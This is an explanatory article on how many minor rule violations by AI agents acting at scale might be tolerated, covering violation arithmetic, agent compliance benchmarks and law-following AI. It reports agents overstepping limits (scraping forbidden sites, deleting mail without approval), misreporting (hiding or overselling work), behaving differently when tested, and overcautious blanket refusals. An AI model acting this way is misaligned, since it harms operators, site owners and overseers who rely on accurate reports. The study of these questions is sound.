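# Tolerable rates of minor rule violations by AI agents acting at massive scale

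## Why very large numbers of actions make some violations almost certain

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself. Suppose a retailer uses one to compare suppliers' prices, order from their websites, answer customers' questions and email offers to past customers. Nearly every one of these steps falls under some rule, and in a year the agent takes far more of them than a human clerk could. Even if it rarely errs, it will occasionally email a customer who has asked the shop to stop, or order from a website in a way that the site's terms forbid. Lawyers and AI researchers have only begun to work on how many such breaches people should tolerate and who should decide.

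The retailer is the operator, meaning the company or public body that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. A minor violation is a breach of a law, contract term or policy that by itself does only small, repairable harm. The unwanted email qualifies because an apology and a corrected mailing list mostly settle the matter. Exposure is the number of chances to commit a violation, counted in whatever unit suits the case, such as actions, miles, calls or encounters with a school bus. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by exposure.

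Some definitions of an AI agent are broader than others. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, though they concede that this is almost certainly too demanding for legal purposes. The broader definition is better for counting violations because a system doesn't need expert skill to break a rule.

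### Law, contract and policy

The rules that an agent can break come from different places, and the differences affect what an auditor would count.

Public law binds the operator whether or not it has agreed to anything. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act governs commercial email, including email between businesses, and gives recipients the right to make a sender stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, puts the penalty at up to $53,088 for each email that violates it.

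Contracts can impose very detailed rules on those who accept them. The section on agents in Amazon's *Conditions of Use* requires an agent to identify itself in every request it sends to the site by adding the word "Agent" and its own name to the user agent string, a line of text sent with the request. The agent must also answer truthfully whenever it is asked whether it is a computer, and it must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing.

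An operator's policy may be just an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory as it processed a large volume of mail. The agent broke only Yue's own rule, and whether the breach was minor depends on whether she could recover the messages.

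The same conduct can breach a contract without breaking anti-hacking law. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that shops on Amazon through the customer's own account. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Perplexity declined to add identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so the anti-hacking claims would probably fail. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law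 firm Cooley, explains that the judges left open a claim for breach of Amazon's terms. The court was judging only Amazon's likelihood of success, so the case may yet end differently. An auditor might record no violations by such an assistant if counting only hacking offences, but one at every request if counting breaches of Amazon's terms.

### The arithmetic

If each action has probability p of being a violation, the expected number of violations in N actions is pN.

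The chance of at least one violation takes one more step. A single action is clean with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one tells nothing about the next, all N actions are clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one violation is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−pN), where e is about 2.718. The chance of no violations therefore depends almost entirely on pN and shrinks exponentially as pN grows.

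In this example, whose numbers are invented, a clerk performs 20,000 actions a year and breaks a rule once in 10,000. The retailer's agent has a tenth of the clerk's violation rate, once in 100,000 actions, but it performs 1,000,000 actions a year. The table also includes fifty clerks, who together perform as many actions as the agent.

| | Actions a year | Violation rate | Expected violations | Chance of a year with none |
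|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | about 14% |
| Fifty clerks | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically nil |
| One agent | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |

The clerk has a fair chance of getting through some year without a violation, but the agent has almost no chance of doing so. Greater care helps, but it has to increase with the volume of work. To bring its expected violations down to the clerk's two, the agent would need a violation rate of 1 in 500,000, fifty times better than the clerk's. To have a 95% chance of a year with no violations, it would need a rate of about 1 in 19.5 million, nearly two thousand times better than the clerk's. An operator that promises no violations at all needs a rate of that order, and the promise gets harder to keep with every task it gives the agent.

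When errors come in clusters, the expected number of violations is still pN, provided that p is the average over all the actions, but the formula for the probability of at least one violation no longer holds. For example, a defect that causes the same breach whenever a particular situation arises can produce no violations for months and then thousands. The actual count also varies by chance. If errors are independent and the expected number is ten violations a year, the agent would commit between four and sixteen in about 96% of years, so a rise from eight one year to thirteen the next would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

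### Why a count or a rate misleads by itself

The agent commits five times as many violations as the clerk, but at a tenth of the rate. Either figure can mislead, because the agent's merits depend partly on what would have happened without it. The count is an unfair comparison if the agent has replaced fifty clerks, who would have committed a hundred violations where it commits ten. The rate can mislead if the retailer keeps all its clerks and uses the agent to send offers that nobody would otherwise have had time to write. The ten violations then add to the old total, and the people who receive the unlawful emails gain nothing from the agent's low rate.

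Legal penalties often depend on the number of violations. Ten emails that violate the CAN-SPAM Act expose the sender to a maximum penalty of $530,880, and two emails to $106,176, no matter how many lawful messages the sender also sent. Under the anti-hacking statute in the Amazon case, losses too small to sue over individually can also add up. Cooley notes that a claimant must show, among other things, at least $5,000 of total loss over one year. Losses of ten cents each would reach that sum after 50,000 occurrences.

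The number of violations also multiplies with the number of agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of the day. Working nonstop, these agents would supply as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees; the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye acknowledge that demand may fall short of that supply. But if 100 million agents each behaved like the retailer's, they would commit a billion violations a year, even though each agent's violation rate would be admirable in a clerk.

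### What to divide by

The violation rate depends on the unit of exposure chosen. Amazon's rule about identification applies to every request, and a purchase takes many requests. If an agent sends forty requests per purchase and identifies itself in all of them except the one that submits the payment, its violation rate is 2.5% per request and 100% per purchase. Both figures are accurate, but an operator that could choose between them would have an incentive to report the lower one.

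Counting actions in which no violation was possible creates a subtler distortion. Suppose that all ten of the retail agent's violations were unlawful marketing emails, and that it sent only 5,000 marketing emails among its million actions. Its violation rate for these emails is then 1 in 500. If the clerk's two violations were also marketing emails, out of 10,000 sent, the clerk's rate is 1 in 5,000. The agent therefore breaks the rule ten times as often per marketing email as the clerk does. Its overall rate was ten times lower than the clerk's only because it included so many price comparisons and other harmless steps. This is why a violation rate is defined per chance to commit a violation rather than per action.

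Real data raise the same difficulty. Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, a tool call being a single use of a tool by a model, from the service through which other companies build on its models. The company could not reliably group the calls into the longer sessions they belonged to. Agents that take many small steps, such as those that edit files over and over, therefore weigh more heavily in the sample than agents that finish a job in a few. Anyone who computed a violation rate from such data would get a rate per call, which need not resemble the rate per task or per customer. The study also shows how much a small percentage can contain. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of under a million. (Claude itself did the classifying, so the figure is an estimate.)

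### Law-following AI and the question it leaves open

If violations on this scale result from design choices, one response is to design agents that refuse to commit them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve the people who instruct them but obey the law even when told to break it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principal more than help. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so an agent could be generally disposed to obey the law. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves without granting them rights. They argue most strongly for law-following AI in government work, where officials' immunity from lawsuits weakens other safeguards.

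The proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law. It notes that refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and that a duty to follow literally every law may be too burdensome. It leaves for later research the question "How rigorously should an LFAI (law-following AI) follow the law?", which concerns when an agent should be capable of an action that it predicts may be unlawful. Its tentative answer is "probably not 'never,' at least with respect to some laws". It adds that people aren't expected to comply perfectly with every law either, partly because it can be hard to foresee how a law will apply. *Law-Following AI* (2025), the draft that circulated before publication, said that agents "should be permitted to run some amount of legal risk", while the final version is only open to the possibility. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan,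 2025), written for a wider audience, says that perfect obedience to many laws is unnecessary and probably undesirable, and that someone will therefore have to specify a standard of rigour.

Allowing an agent to take legal risks amounts, at scale, to allowing some rate of violations. Suppose that 10,000 of the retail agent's yearly actions are legally doubtful, and that it goes ahead with each at an estimated 1% chance of illegality. If its estimates are accurate, about a hundred of them will be unlawful. The agent takes these risks knowingly, and it will also make plain mistakes, which a disposition to obey the law does not prevent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes instilling that disposition as already challenging with present agents, and warns that current methods may not work on faster and more capable ones.

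What counts as obeying the law is also unclear. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a reply to the proposal, objects that the proposal does not settle whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. The choice matters a good deal for a violation rate. An agent that hides an unsubscribe link in tiny grey type might commit no violation if the law is read literally, but one with every email if it is read according to its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for researchers to measure how far AI systems comply with the law as they carry out tasks in different fields and jurisdictions, and researchers would have to choose between these readings to do so.

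A standard of tolerance for the retailer's agent would have to define which violations qualify, perhaps including a stray offer emailed to a customer who unsubscribed months earlier, but not a forged invoice. It would have to set a permitted rate and specify what the rate is measured against, or the operator could meet the target by choosing a larger denominator. It would also need a way to find violations that nobody complains about, and a rule on whether the operator may do the checking itself. Finally, it would have to set consequences for violations below the permitted rate as well as above it, since a customer who lost money to one of the ten tolerated violations may still expect the retailer to pay it back.

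## How often AI agents break rules in tests and in use

The retail agent's rate of one violation in 100,000 actions was invented. Measured rates for real agents range from 1% to nearly 100% in tests, while the few figures from everyday use are around 2% or far lower. Much of the gap arises because most tests count only situations where the easiest way to finish a job breaks a rule, and leave out the far more common situations where no rule stands in the way.

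### Rules the agent could have looked up

Comparing suppliers' prices usually involves scraping, the automated collection of a website's content, which many websites forbid. For *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gathered the terms of service of 1,895 of the world's most visited websites, along with each site's robots.txt, a small file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. At least one of the two documents prohibited scraping at 1,626 of the sites. The researchers then told six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to scrape each site's landing page. They counted a violation if an agent fetched anything other than the legal pages from a site that prohibited scraping.

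When the prompt contained only the instruction to scrape, five of the six models almost never complied with the prohibition, and Grok 4.2 complied at 11% of the sites. When the prompt also included links to the two documents, compliance ranged from 5% to 42% across the models. With the full text pasted in, compliance rose above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini but was only 3% for Qwen3 Max.

The agents often read the rules and scraped anyway. When its prompt included the links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, yet it complied at only 14% of the sites. In about 70% of the cases where agents gave a reason for a violation, they pointed out that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, they misread the terms as permission. Relying on robots.txt is a serious mistake in this sample, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites that prohibited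 scraping did so only in their terms.

Imperial and colleagues also asked 180 online participants to decide, for each of 15 sites, whether to press a button that would scrape it. Given the plain request, participants declined to scrape 48.9% of the sites that prohibited it. They declined far more often than any of the agents, so the paper's summary is misleading when it calls human and AI compliance comparable. But participants also declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that did not prohibit it, which suggests general caution more than knowledge of the rules. Claude, with the rules pasted into its prompt, distinguished between the two groups much more sharply, refusing at 83.6% of the prohibited sites and 8.2% of the others. Even after a stern legal warning, the figures for people were 65.1% and 45.8%. The comparison is also uneven because the agents were told to scrape the sites, not asked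 whether to.

Agents can also have a low violation rate because they refuse indiscriminately. When the prompt told the agents to ignore a site's terms, Claude refused on 99.7% of the prohibited sites and 98.5% of the others. An operator who counted only violations would have judged this nearly perfect and missed the unnecessary refusals.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found similar carelessness in commercial tasks such as building websites and designing merchandise. Agents picked copyrighted works although public-domain alternatives were available. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did so more often under time pressure.

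*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents comply with European Union law. The researchers wrote 60 harmless requests and expanded them into 600 variants, spread evenly over data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. Seven models attempted each request ten times, and an attempt counted as illegal if any of the agent's tool calls contained an unlawful choice. The illegal share ranged from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62% for Qwen3 14B, but the margins of error were eight or nine points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The rates also cover only attempts in which the agent used the necessary tool. The researchers discarded the rest, which left as few as about 30% of attempts in one area.

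Showing an agent the law does not reliably make it comply. Lichkovski and colleagues tried this on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about as well without the text of the relevant articles as with it. The Aithos Foundation found a larger effect with LARA, a test that places models in simulated businesses where they can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. In the first round, 18 models complied with EU privacy and AI law in 14% to 56% of runs. In the follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the agent's standing instructions also included an order to obey the law, the text of the statute and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

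The foundation also checked whether the models followed their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke its maker's policy in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%. These figures are less reliable than the legal ones, because AI judges interpreted vaguely worded policies and no lawyer checked the results.

In most of LARA's scenarios, as one reader of the follow-up pointed out, the operator itself asks for the illegal act. For example, a telecom company tells its agent to collect details of customers' lifestyles for advertisers, or an executive tells an assistant to hide from a dentist's receptionist that it is an AI. Another reader replied that such contradictory instructions are realistic, since a company's legal department might write the standing instructions while its marketing department makes the requests. Both readers are right. Operators do issue conflicting instructions, but because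 LARA measures which of two such instructions an agent obeys, its results give little idea of how often an agent breaks the law when nobody has asked it to.

### Pressure to finish, and rules out of sight

Following a rule can also conflict with saving money or meeting a deadline. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation called for purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty for breaking it, and repeated each request 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model.

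Those averages overstate disobedience, because a third of the combinations used a prompt that described certification as not mandatory, and another third used one that announced the regulation without telling the model to comply. When the prompt stated a clear requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Some of them complied less often when the prompt also mentioned a small penalty. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% when told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the saving from buying uncertified, so even a modest chance of escaping it made the violation profitable on average.

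Deadlines had the largest effect. When the softer wording was combined with a small fine and an urgent request, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, but no other model exceeded 45%. Because the softer wording left the duty itself unclear, this result is weaker evidence of lawbreaking than the drop in compliance caused by the fine.

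Okamoto and colleagues also found that in 4.0% of 6,743 violations, or about 270, the agent recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning the rule. The share ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and two of the four most compliant models had the highest shares. An operator that picks the agent with the fewest violations may therefore get one whose remaining violations are harder to spot.

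*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in 97 scenarios where the agent cannot fully complete its task without breaking a rule. The scenarios were set in seven invented organisations, and there were 13,968 runs in all. Lee, Hwang and colleagues varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was told to keep going until the job was done, with automatic reminders if it stopped. The table gives the average violation rates.

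| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary instructions | Told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's own request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Very few of the violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of cases where an agent with orders to keep going broke a rule in a document, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In a smaller sample reviewed by a language model, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in fewer than half of the runs in that sample, so an operator that relies on an agent's own reports would undercount violations.

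The average also combines two very different groups of models. Under ordinary instructions, six models broke documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. When the models were ordered to keep going, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Since all the models faced identical tasks, much of the violation rate must depend on how developers build and train them. However, Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used only one program to run the agents.

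Better training would help less with violations that an agent cannot recognise. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, an innocuously named reference sheet, contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, and nothing the agent can read reveals the restriction. In 60 cases of this kind, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each committed the violation 54 to 59 times (90% to 98%). They also each made mistakes in 2 to 8 of 60 matching cases where the action was allowed.

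These rates reflect missing information more than disobedience. Wu and Gong built a separate check that consulted the company's records of who may see what before allowing an action. It judged 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a conventional filter that looked only at the content. The operator can prevent more violations like these by connecting its records to the agent than by choosing a more obedient model.

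### From test rates to rates in use

Rates in everyday use are much lower. In 2026, researchers used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They found that the agent severely oversold its work in 1.8% of sessions, giving a seriously misleading account of how complete or well tested it was. The sessions came from a public collection and the researchers' own work, so they do not represent coding in general. Each session contains many actions, so the rate per action would be lower still.

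*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced forbidden content on prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and how often it did so in a large sample of real ChatGPT conversations. These figures allow a direct comparison between hard cases and ordinary use, but they cover what a chatbot wrote, not actions an agent took.

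| Forbidden content | Rate on hard prompts | Per 100,000 responses in use | Hard-prompt rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

No single factor converts the rates on the hard prompts into the rates in use. Violent content was more than twice as common as sexual content on the hard prompts, but only one-eighth as common in use. Extremist content appeared in use but never on the hard prompts.

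The hard-prompt figure is a conditional rate, the probability of a violation given that the model has met a certain kind of situation. The base rate is the probability over everything it does. Let s be the share of actions that meet the situation, c the conditional rate, and d the violation rate in all other actions. Then:

base rate = s × c + (1 − s) × d

Suppose the retail agent takes a million actions a year, and 200 of them (1 in 5,000) bring it to a point where it can finish a task only by breaking a rule in a company document. *Unfinished-Bench* counts violations per task, so each such task should count once. At the average conditional rate of 43.6%, the agent would commit about 87 violations a year, a base rate of 8.7 per 100,000 actions. At GLM 5.3's rate of 1.0% it would commit 2, and at gpt-oss-120b's 89.7% about 179. Breaking a rule in one in a million of its other actions would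 add about one more violation a year.

The share of actions in which the conflict arises (s) matters as much as the conditional rate of violation (c). If the conflict arose in 1 in 500 actions, the 87 violations would become 872. Tests like these measure c but not s. The share depends on the operator's business, how clearly the operator writes its rules and how often it sets tasks that the rules forbid, so two operators with the same model could have very different base rates.

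For some rules, the situations that tempt an agent to break them are common in ordinary use. Of the sites that Imperial and colleagues classified, 86% prohibited scraping. If the retailer's agent visited these sites at random, with plain instructions and a model that almost never complied, it would break a site's rules on roughly 86% of its visits. In this case, the high violation rate in tests is close to the rate in ordinary use, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as artificial.

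The conditional rate, c, may change outside the laboratory, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured c will be too low. Artificial cues in a test could also lead a model to behave worse than it would in real use.

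### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer can avoid estimating s separately by testing on a random sample of real work, where hard situations come up as often as they do in use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the model would respond badly after release.

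For most kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast was within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, but they found this in 35.2. The method predicted the direction of large changes well, but over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

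Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and accounts, and it is risky to let an untested model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's internal coding agents. When the second model had access to the original code and records of earlier replies, another model could pick out the real session only about half the time, no better than guessing.

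Replaying real work still misses very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that never appear in the test. The method relies on variation in a model's responses to the same query (a single input). A query that usually produces a safe answer might produce a harmful one in one attempt out of a thousand. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by running the query many times, or by calculating directly how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

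Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, so that a deployment of n queries should contain about one query above it. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n, Q(n) often follows the pattern

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

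where C and k are constants. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q(n) rises towards 1. Taking logarithms once more turns the curve into a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

In an example with invented numbers, a test of 1,000 queries finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. In logarithms to base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 3 at n = 100 to 2 at n = 1,000, and the formula makes it shrink by the same third with every further tenfold increase in n. At 10,000 queries it is 1.33, which gives a Q(n) of about 4.6%. At 100,000 it is 0.89, which gives about 13%. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would therefore fail roughly one time in eight, although only one of the 1,000 test queries had a failure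 probability above 1%.

The same curve yields the chance of at least one failure. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The formula for the retail agent, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the special case in which every action carries the same risk. Letting the risk vary is more realistic, because an agent that reliably handles ordinary orders may fail often on a few awkward ones.

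Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, mainly by forecasting whether they would give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were, and some of the rest missed by far more. The forecasts erred on the side of caution more often than not. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

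A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten may be good enough to judge whether a catastrophe is likely at all. It is much less useful for enforcing a permitted rate of minor violations, because a forecast of ten unlawful emails a year could mean anything from one to a hundred. The researchers also scored single responses and multiple-choice answers, not long tasks that take an agent many steps.

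The method also assumes that the test queries are the same kind the model will receive later. The researchers did not study what happens when users change their habits or adversaries adapt to the model. An operator that gives its agent a new tool, or deploys it in a country with different laws, would need new tests before relying on the old forecast.

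## Whether AI agents should be held to perfect obedience

An operator that could forecast its agent's violation rate exactly would still have to decide what rate to aim for, and that target may not need to be zero. In August 2025, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI, the proposal that agents should refuse to break the law even when told to. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records no consensus, but it infers from earlier writing on law enforcement that, for many laws, agents should probably not be held to perfect obedience.

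The case for tolerating some minor violations has four premises: prevention takes more resources as violations get rarer, a stricter agent refuses more lawful work, lawmakers wrote many rules expecting patchy enforcement, and some disobedience is necessary for the law to change.

### The rising cost of prevention

Long before AI agents existed, economists argued that the best number of human crimes is above zero, since the last few offences usually cost far more to prevent than the first few. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), added the harm from offences to the cost of fighting them and asked what level of enforcement would make the total smallest. George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), reasoned that a society should aim for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford.

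The numbers in this example are invented. Without checks, the retailer's agent would commit 80 minor violations a year, and each would do $100 of harm. Each round of checks costs $800 a year and halves the remaining violations.

| Rounds of checks | Violations a year | Harm | Cost of checks | Total | Cost per violation prevented by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 | |
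| 1 | 40 | $4,000 | $800 | $4,800 | $20 |
| 2 | 20 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $3,600 | $40 |
| 3 | 10 | $1,000 | $2,400 | $3,400 | $80 |
| 4 | 5 | $500 | $3,200 | $3,700 | $160 |

The total is lowest after three rounds, with ten violations left. A fourth round would spend $160 to prevent each $100 of harm.

The retailer pays for the checks but its customers suffer the harm, so without penalties it would save the most money by running no checks. Becker proposed setting penalties that account for the chance of detection. If regulators catch one violation in 50, a $5,000 fine makes each violation cost the retailer $100 on average, and three rounds of checks become its cheapest choice too.

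The economic argument justifies tolerating some violations, but it doesn't justify any fixed rate, because the best rate can change with scale. Suppose that the agent takes ten million actions a year instead of one million, and would commit 800 violations without checks. If each round is a change to the software that still costs $800 a year, six rounds are now worth paying for, and they leave 12.5 violations. The best number of violations has risen only from 10 to 12.5, while the best rate has fallen from 10 per million actions to 1.25. If a person or a second model has to inspect every action, however, each round costs $8,000, the best number rises to 100, and the best rate stays at 10 per million. Where better software can prevent violations, the permitted rate should therefore fall as the agent does more work.

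Stigler also warned against punishing small offences as severely as large ones. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Similarly, if an operator had to shut down its agent after a single stray email, it would have little reason to guard more carefully against fraud than against stray emails.

### Lawful work lost to caution

An agent often cannot be sure whether an action is lawful. The retail agent faced 10,000 doubtful actions a year, each with a 1% chance of being illegal. To avoid all legal risk, it would have to refuse all of them, giving up about 9,900 lawful actions to prevent about 100 violations. If a lawful action is worth $5 and a violation does $100 of harm, refusing them all would forgo $49,500 of value to prevent $10,000 of harm.

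More generally, let q be the chance that an action is illegal, B its value if lawful and V the harm if it is not. Refusing is better when q × V is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means when

q > B / (B + V)

With these figures, the agent should refuse once the chance of illegality exceeds about 4.8%. If a violation would do $10,000 of harm, the threshold drops to about 0.05%. The agent should be more cautious when a violation would do more harm, but the threshold reaches zero only if refusing a lawful action costs nothing.

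Sometimes refusing is dangerous. Lawfare gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who imagines a small branch sticking out onto a road. A human driver would drift across the double yellow line to pass it. A self-driving car that never crosses the line might stop dead, and the driver behind might crash into it.

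An agent's caution about breaking one law can lead it to break another. Lawfare describes an agent that has learned in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and therefore denies a man a request that it would grant a woman. Such refusals might be unlawful discrimination, and an operator that counted only violations of the original rule would miss them.

One reply is that a better agent can both break fewer rules and refuse fewer requests. In the scraping tests, once Claude had the rules in its prompt, it distinguished prohibited sites from permitted ones much more sharply than people did. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats the effect of legal compliance on performance as an open empirical question. It suggests that compliance could even be an "alignment subsidy", because customers in fields such as healthcare and finance may value an agent that understands the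 law.

A more skilled agent has fewer doubtful cases, but in those that remain someone must still choose between the risk of breaking a rule and the risk of blocking a lawful action. The agent could ask a person each time, but answering 10,000 questions a year would use up much of the labour it was supposed to save. This doesn't excuse violations of clear rules. For example, an agent can check whether a customer's address is on the unsubscribe list without blocking any lawful email.

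### Rules written for patchy enforcement

Lawmakers often pass a rule knowing that officials will enforce it only now and then. Hartzog and colleagues argue that automation could make such rules much harsher than anyone intended. They would deliberately preserve some inefficiency. For example, if cameras detect offences automatically, people should review the results or hear appeals. Even red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Hartzog and colleagues also acknowledge that discretion harms some people, since police officers can use it to stop drivers because of their race.

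A dispute over web fonts shows what can happen when patchy enforcement ends. Many websites load fonts from Google's servers, which sends each visitor's IP address to the company. After a German court ruled that this violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a lawyer in Austria used automated tools to find such sites and send their owners letters threatening lawsuits. The letters began in July 2022 and went mainly to small website operators. They demanded €100 in damages and €90 in legal costs, according to EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022).

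Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, followed 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years and compared changes in Austria with changes elsewhere. Within three months, the legal threats had reduced non-compliance in Austria by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, an under-enforced rule can become over-enforced when sending a legal threat costs almost nothing.

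When enforcement takes little effort, people can also manufacture claims. A German website owner paid a demand for €170 and then sued to recover the money. According to heise online's *Google Fonts Warning Wave*, the defendant had used a crawler to find sites with Google Fonts and other software to visit the owner's page automatically. The Bundesgerichtshof (2026), Germany's highest civil court, has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it is an abuse to create the conditions for a claim artificially in order to profit from it.

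However, this evidence concerns enforcement against people. Perfect enforcement can harm them through surveillance, fines and the loss of mercy, but an agent's obedience to a rule causes none of these harms. The Austrian result even lends some support to strictness, because the rule was probably not very hard to follow if so many sites could comply within three months.

Strict agents would still deprive people of leeway they have when they do things themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that a car that obeyed every traffic law would not exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency, though the public and lawmakers implicitly accept that people do. It also notes that conduct that is harmless from a person can do real damage at the speed and scale of an AI system, which is a reason to be stricter with machines. A shopper who copies a few prices from a website causes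 no trouble, but thousands of agents doing so every minute could slow the site for everyone.

Past leniency toward people may therefore have arisen because a rule was too harsh, or only because one person could do little harm. Only the first is a reason to extend that leniency to agents. If lawmakers think a rule is too harsh, they would do better to rewrite it than to leave each developer to guess how much disobedience they meant to allow.

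### Disobedience and legal change

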